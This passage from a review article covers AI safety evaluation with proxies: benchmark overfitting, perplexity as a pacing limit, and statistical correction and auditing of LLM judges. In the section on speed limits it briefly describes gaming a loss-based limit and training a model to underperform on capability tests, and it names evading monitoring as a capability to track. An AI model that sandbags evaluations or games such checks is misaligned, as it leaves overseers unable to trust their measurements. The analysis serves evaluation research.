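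Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second, and it widened the gap by 12% on a third. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned only the first benchmark's surface features. That conclusion is too strong, because the method also closed 69% of the gap on a fourth benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. The evidence on jailbreaks is more consistent. Three teams each optimised one benchmark, and the winning methods' average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. In the main experiment, the agents maximised the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't win by neglecting one.

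The winning methods could still neglect whatever the score left out. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but this check would miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points in following instructions. That ability fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict this, with the check setting the lower bound on how far the ability could fall. The drops don't prove that the theorem applies here, because narrow training may damage this ability even without selection, and scores for general knowledge mostly held up.

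In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 optimised the audit score directly, so the audit is no longer an independent check.

Researchers can also distort results by using models to choose the test questions. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied benchmarks where the task is to pick the more acceptable of two sentences. LLMs checked the answer key, with native speakers' choices as the reference. Among questions where most people supported the key, other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main LLM checker rejected than on those it accepted. Removing every question it rejected raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing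 random questions did. The ranking of models barely changed, but the filtering removed many questions that people answer correctly and models get wrong.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist raised the same problem for policy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by *perplexity* and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen:

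perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct token).

The *pretraining loss* is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both are better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's internal code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That is a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

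Loss has a good record as a measure that people only observe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) calls it a good candidate for one tracking measure. But loss earned that record when developers had no reason to keep it from improving.

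In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them. Loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have reached a limit first, although it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

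Developers could also make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. One crude method would be to lower the probability the model outputs for the correct token from 90% to 70%, which would raise the loss on that token from 0.11 to 0.36 but leave the model's first choice the same. An inspector could probably detect and undo this, but changes to the training would be harder to spot. A limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

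In the usual form of Goodhart's law, people push a proxy up and the true value doesn't rise with it. Here, developers would keep the proxy constant while the capability it stands for kept rising by other routes. GPT-4o and o1 show that this can happen even when nobody is trying to evade a limit.

Kaplan's objections count against using loss as the only measure, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters, but developers could try to manipulate them too, for example by training a model to underperform on capability tests.

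Another approach is to limit the inputs to AI development instead of the outputs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. They require a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does, which leaves nothing to relabel but also restricts safety research.

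## How can a few expensive measurements check and correct a proxy?

A proxy can go wrong in a new setting or under optimisation while its scores still look normal, so researchers who rely on one need to keep taking some reference measurements. A few hundred measurements on randomly chosen cases can correct bias in the proxy's average. Finding the individual cases that the proxy gets wrong is much harder, and a few hundred measurements give almost no information about very rare failures.

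### Correcting an average

Suppose an LLM judge flags 30% of 10,000 chatbot outputs as harmful, and people label a random 200 of them:

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 44 | 18 | 62 |
| Judge passes | 4 | 134 | 138 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

In this sample the judge flags 31% and people flag 24%, so the judge's rate is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points from the judge's 30% on the whole collection gives a corrected rate of 23%.

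Statisticians named this method *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. As Ji and colleagues explain, it is closely related to methods that biostatisticians developed for missing data in the 1990s. If *S* is the proxy's score and *Y* the reference, then

estimate = average *S* over all cases + average (*Y* − *S*) over the labelled cases.

If the labelled cases are a random sample, the second term equals, on average, the mean of *Y* minus the mean of *S* for the whole collection. The two means of *S* cancel, which leaves the mean of *Y*. This works however bad the judge is, because the judge's quality affects only the precision of the estimate. With *n* labelled cases and *N* others, the variance is

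Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *S*)/*n*.

The first term is negligible here. In the second, *Y* − *S* is −1 for 18 outputs, +1 for 4 and zero for the rest, so its variance is 22/200 − 0.07² = 0.105. The standard error is therefore 2.3 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 24%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. People would have to label about 330 outputs to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

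Researchers can do slightly better by applying only part of the correction:

estimate = average *Y* over the labelled cases + *λ* × (average *S* over all cases − average *S* over the labelled cases).

Setting the weight *λ* to 1 gives the estimate above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is roughly the covariance of *Y* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Here it is about two-thirds, which gives an estimate of 23.3% with a standard error of 2.1 points.

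The weight matters much more when harm is rare. Suppose the earlier judge, with 95% sensitivity and specificity, is used where 1% of outputs are harmful. It mislabels 5% of outputs, so *Y* − *S* has nearly five times the variance of *Y*, and the full correction is much worse than ignoring the judge. With the best weight, about 0.16, people need to label roughly 1,400 outputs for a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1,600 without the judge and 9,400 with the correction based on sensitivity and specificity.

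PPI assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. If people label whichever cases are convenient, the correction inherits that sample's bias, as Meta's estimate of scam accounts did. PPI also corrects only the average. Subtracting seven points from every score leaves their order unchanged, so it does not make the proxy better at screening, and a policy trained on the corrected scores would learn the same mistakes. Ji and colleagues' method instead learns to predict the reference from the proxy and other recorded features, so it can learn, for example, that a judge is too harsh on long outputs. In large samples, it is never less precise than using the reference labels alone.

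### At most a doubling

How many human labels can a judge save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference, the judge multiplies the value of each reference label by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

no matter how many outputs it scores. In the example with 200 labels, *ρ*² is 0.54 and the limit is 2.2. They then prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. In that case, the judge is worth at most a doubling of the reference labels.

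To see why, suppose a model gets 1% of questions wrong and the judge misjudges 1% of its answers. The correlation is highest when the judge catches every wrong answer and all its errors are false alarms. Even then, half its flags are false, and *ρ*² is just under one half.

The proof assumes that the judge and the reference both give yes-or-no scores, that the reference labels come from a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and doesn't use information about which prompts are difficult. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the reference on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model answers correctly. This upper limit makes most sense if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, as when a judge marks a multiple-choice test by answering the questions itself.

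The doubling limit does not apply in the example, because the judge agrees with people on 89% of outputs and the chatbot is harmless on only 76%. But if a chatbot is harmless on 99% of outputs, a judge has to agree with people on more than 99% to avoid the limit. A given judge therefore becomes less helpful for measuring a model's remaining failures as the model becomes safer.

A judge can agree with people often without reducing the number of human labels needed. If 1% of outputs are harmful and a judge flags a random 1%, it agrees with people 98% of the time and its overall flag rate is exactly right. But its flags contain no information about which outputs are harmful, so researchers need as many human labels as they would without the judge.

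Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no scores, the saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of model.

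One way round the limit is to use a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If it makes half as many, using it could be equivalent to having up to four times as many labels. Such a judge is plausible for work that is easier to check than to do. However, researchers most want help with new models whose work is hard to check, and the limit is most likely to apply to those models.

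### How many labels, and for which cases?

Researchers can also plan the reference labels before the study instead of collecting some afterwards to justify the judge. Kim proposes a two-stage design in which an LLM rates every item and people rate a subset, with a known probability of selection for each item. Suppose a study needs the precision of *n*\* human ratings, and the LLM's ratings explain a share *R*² of the variance in people's. Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of human ratings gives

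*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²),

where *N* is now the total number of items. With *n*\* = 200 and *R*² = 0.7, people have to rate 65 of 2,000 items. More LLM ratings hardly help after that, because *n* can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60.

An *R*² of 0.7 is optimistic. At Dorner and colleagues' limit of 0.5, the minimum is 100 ratings. GPT-5's scores in the best-of-N study described earlier had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which gives an *R*² of 0.22 and a minimum of 156 ratings. Researchers have to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the study will be less precise than planned.

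Because the selection probabilities are known, researchers can label some kinds of item more often than others without biasing the result. An item with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten, and one with a 50% chance counts as two. In one of Kim's examples, *R*² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best design has people rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, a total of 94, compared with about 102 if every item has the same chance of selection. The saving is small, and the largest Kim reports is 12.9%.

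Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, add prices. For the full PPI correction with random selection, the best share of cases to label is

√[ (proxy cost / reference cost) × *M* / (Var(*Y*) − *M*) ],

where *M* is the average squared difference between proxy and reference. If *M* is close to Var(*Y*) or above it, researchers should drop the proxy and use only the reference. In the running example, *M* is 0.11 and Var(*Y*) is 0.18. With a judge at $0.001 per output and crowdworkers at $0.083, people should label about 14% of outputs. With lawyers at $16, they should label about 1%. The judge reduces the cost of reaching a given precision by 28% in the first case and 39% in the second. Even a free judge could save only 40%, because people still have to measure its errors.

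Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule for sending people more of the cases where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Each case's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error, capped at 100%. This can save a lot if some cases are much harder than others, but it needs good estimates of where the judge will fail. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and unknown noise, so that a cheap specialised judge can handle the topics on which it is reliable.

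A much simpler design may provide most of the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorted outputs into ten groups by judge score, had people label the same share of each group, and averaged the human labels, weighting each group by its size. The judge's scores affect which outputs people label but don't enter the estimate directly. The researchers tested this design on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, where people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer.

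Without the grouping, the mean squared error was 7–62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for most of the question-answering systems. With the grouping, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1–5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores. The same overlap appears in the running example. If people label 60 flagged outputs and 140 unflagged ones, the weighted average has a standard error of about 2.0 points, almost the same as PPI with the best weight.

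Labelling some groups more heavily than others was riskier. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to allocate human labels, the squared error fell by half for one system but rose by 72% for another. For the second system, the judge's confidence was almost total in its highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. But people found that the evidence supported only 77% of the group's answers. Under this rule, an overconfident judge's mistakes therefore get fewer human checks.

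Pilot labels can show where people's judgments vary, but reusing them in the final estimate can introduce bias. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the question-answering systems, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88–94% of the time. Sampling equal shares from each group seems the best default, unless researchers have good evidence about where the judge fails.

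### Looking for misses

Many researchers use all their expensive measurements on the cases the proxy ranks highest. This removes false alarms but can't reveal misses. If people in the running example read all 3,000 flagged outputs, they would find about 2,130 harmful ones and might report a rate of 21%. They would never see the roughly 200 harmful outputs among the 7,000 that the judge passed, a problem the random sample revealed with just four labels.

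In attribution patching, patching only the top-ranked nodes has the same weakness. The sampling test that Kramár and colleagues propose therefore covers the remaining nodes.

Each run of their test patches a random set of nodes together. Subtracting the average effect of the sets without a given node from the average effect of the sets with it gives an estimate of that node's own effect, so each run provides a little information about every node. The researchers then use the data to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any node in the remainder. In one test, which covered all nodes outside the top 1,024, the bound came close to the largest missed effect fairly quickly. In another, no large effect had been missed, and the bound kept shrinking with more runs.

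The test assumes that the effect of patching several nodes is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda found that the combined effect for neighbouring layers was up to 1.75 times the sum, so this assumption can fail. Patching fewer nodes per run reduces the resulting bias but makes the test slower.

For LLM judges, researchers can check random cases from the remainder one at a time. As with repeated failed attacks, *n* checks without a miss give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the share of misses. If people check 300 of the 7,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful, which still allows up to 70. For attribution patching, 3,000 single patches that find no important node could still miss up to 2.7 million of the 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, which is why patching many nodes together, as Kramár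 and colleagues do, is so useful.

The bound is nearly useless for rare catastrophic failures. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot gives usable help with a weapon in no more than one of every million conversations, reviewers would have to read three million random conversations without finding a case. At $16 each, this would cost $48 million. If the reviewers recognise only half of such failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The calculation also assumes that future conversations resemble past ones, which is least likely when attackers are looking for weaknesses.

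Researchers therefore have to search for rare failures as well as sample for them. They can use a second proxy with different errors to pick out suspicious cases from the remaining ones, or have red-teamers try to produce failures that the judge misses. But a search that finds no failures does not bound the failure rate unless each case had a known chance of being selected.

### Learning from attribution patching's errors

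An exact patch measures a component's true effect, which also shows the error in the estimate of that effect. If other components have similar errors, a few exact patches can improve many estimates. Zhang and colleagues' method, GUIDED-AP, does this in two ways.

The first way uses components of the same model on a single prompt. For each layer, the researchers patch 64 neurons drawn evenly from high, middle and low ranks, and subtract each neuron's estimated effect from its exact effect. They add the median of these errors to the estimate for every neuron they have not patched, and patch another 192 neurons with the largest estimates. Suppose five of the errors are −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and +0.50. Adding the median, −0.03, would correct the typical estimate, but adding the mean, +0.08, would make most estimates worse. The median gave lower errors than the mean in all nine combinations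 of model and task.

On Gemma 2 9B, GUIDED-AP had a 17–26% lower average error across all neurons than patching the neurons with the largest estimates for the same computing time. The reduction was 11–24% on two larger models, Qwen3 14B and 32B. But the error was already small, as attribution patching alone was off by less than 2% of the total size of the effects on Gemma. Both approaches also found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. GUIDED-AP therefore helps researchers who want accurate sizes for thousands of small effects, but adds almost nothing for those who want a short list of important neurons.

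The second way uses a component's measured errors on some prompts to correct its estimates on others. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each head, and added these to the heads' average estimates on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, the error of the average effects fell by 75–79%. This isn't comparable with the 17–26% improvement, mainly because the baseline here is uncorrected attribution patching instead of more exact patches. The result also concerns averages over many prompts instead of effects on one, attention heads instead of neurons, and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, where the correction helps at all, it takes about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute it uses. For shorter analyses, exact patching is the better use of the compute.

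The correction can also make estimates worse. On the IOI task, it raised the error of the average effects in Qwen2.5 7B by 52%, probably because the researchers had chosen which heads to measure on each prompt by the size of their estimated effects. Suppose a head's estimates are right on average but tend to be too high on the prompts where they are large. If the researchers measure the head only on those prompts, the correction will lower an average that was already right. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large.

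The single-prompt method fails for the same reason if researchers skip the representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the remaining neurons by the median error of only the top-ranked ones, in eight of nine settings the results were worse than with no shift. On IOI in Gemma, the error almost doubled. Exact patches of the top-ranked components can verify those components, but correcting the others requires a representative sample.

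### Auditing a proxy in use

A correction based on last month's labels may not fit this month's outputs. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* showed that drift can be undetectable if people stop measuring the outcomes of cases the proxy approves, so audits have to include those cases. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) argues that even a very accurate judge can't exactly reproduce people's preferences between models, because those preferences are noisy. A good judge lets researchers sample human preferences less often, but reliable rankings still require continued sampling.

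*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes such an audit of a judge that decides which machine-written explanations users see. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, including some that the judge approved, some that it sent for revision and some that it rejected, with extra cases from newly added items. The developers retune the judge if its agreement with people falls outside the range of human raters' agreement. Its agreement stayed within that range throughout a large online experiment, but the reviewers repeatedly noticed kinds of failure that the agreement scores had not revealed. One weakness of the rule is that the range widens when human raters disagree more, so the judge faces a looser standard on the hardest samples.

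A weekly audit of 300 approved outputs can detect changes in common errors but not in rare ones. Suppose reviewers raise an alarm if they find at least 16 misses. If the miss rate is 3%, a false alarm will occur in about 2% of weeks. If the rate doubles to 6%, reviewers have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the change in the first week. But if the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, they will usually find no misses either before or after the change.

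When a judge's average score falls, either the product or the judge may have changed. Companies can update a judge without changing its programming interface or telling its users. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) separates the two causes with *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labeled outputs that the current judge repeatedly rescores. Because the anchors never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

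Testing for a shift after every new score creates another problem, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a new chance to raise a false alarm each time. In Li's experiments, this common practice raised a false alarm in 67–75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead treats the test as a series of fair bets against the hypothesis of no change. If nothing has changed, a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Researchers can therefore check the result as often as they like without pushing the false alarm rate above the limit they chose. With a limit of 10%, Li's method raised false alarms in about 3% of runs.

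The method detected a change of judge far more often with more anchors and more frequent checks. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 outputs, it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

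Anchors can't show that an unchanged judge has become less accurate on new outputs. If a new chatbot writes in a style that the judge scores inaccurately, the anchor scores stay the same and the chatbot's scores may even rise. Only fresh human labels can reveal this, so a good audit needs both anchors and a human-labeled random sample of recent outputs.

Some proposals set fixed thresholds for reviewing a proxy. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests an alert if scores on fixed cases move more than 5% from their baseline, and a formal review if people override more than 15% of the judge's decisions. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they ignore sample size. If the true override rate is 10% and people review 40 decisions a week, the observed rate will exceed 15% by chance about one week in ten.

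Known changes should trigger revalidation without waiting for an alarm:

| Event | What may have changed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the judge, or new instructions for it | The same output may get a different score | Anchor scores first, then fresh human labels if they have moved |
| A new model or product version to evaluate | Its outputs may fool the judge in new ways | Human labels on its outputs, including those the judge approves |
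| Training or selection on the proxy's scores | High scores may increasingly reflect the proxy's errors | The reference at several points during training |
| New users, topics or languages | The mix of cases, or the error rates within each kind | Human labels on the new kinds of case |

The response to a miss should also depend on how serious it is. One more misjudged joke in a sample of 300 is probably noise, but if the judge approves even one output with working instructions for a weapon, researchers should stop relying on it for such cases until they know why it failed.
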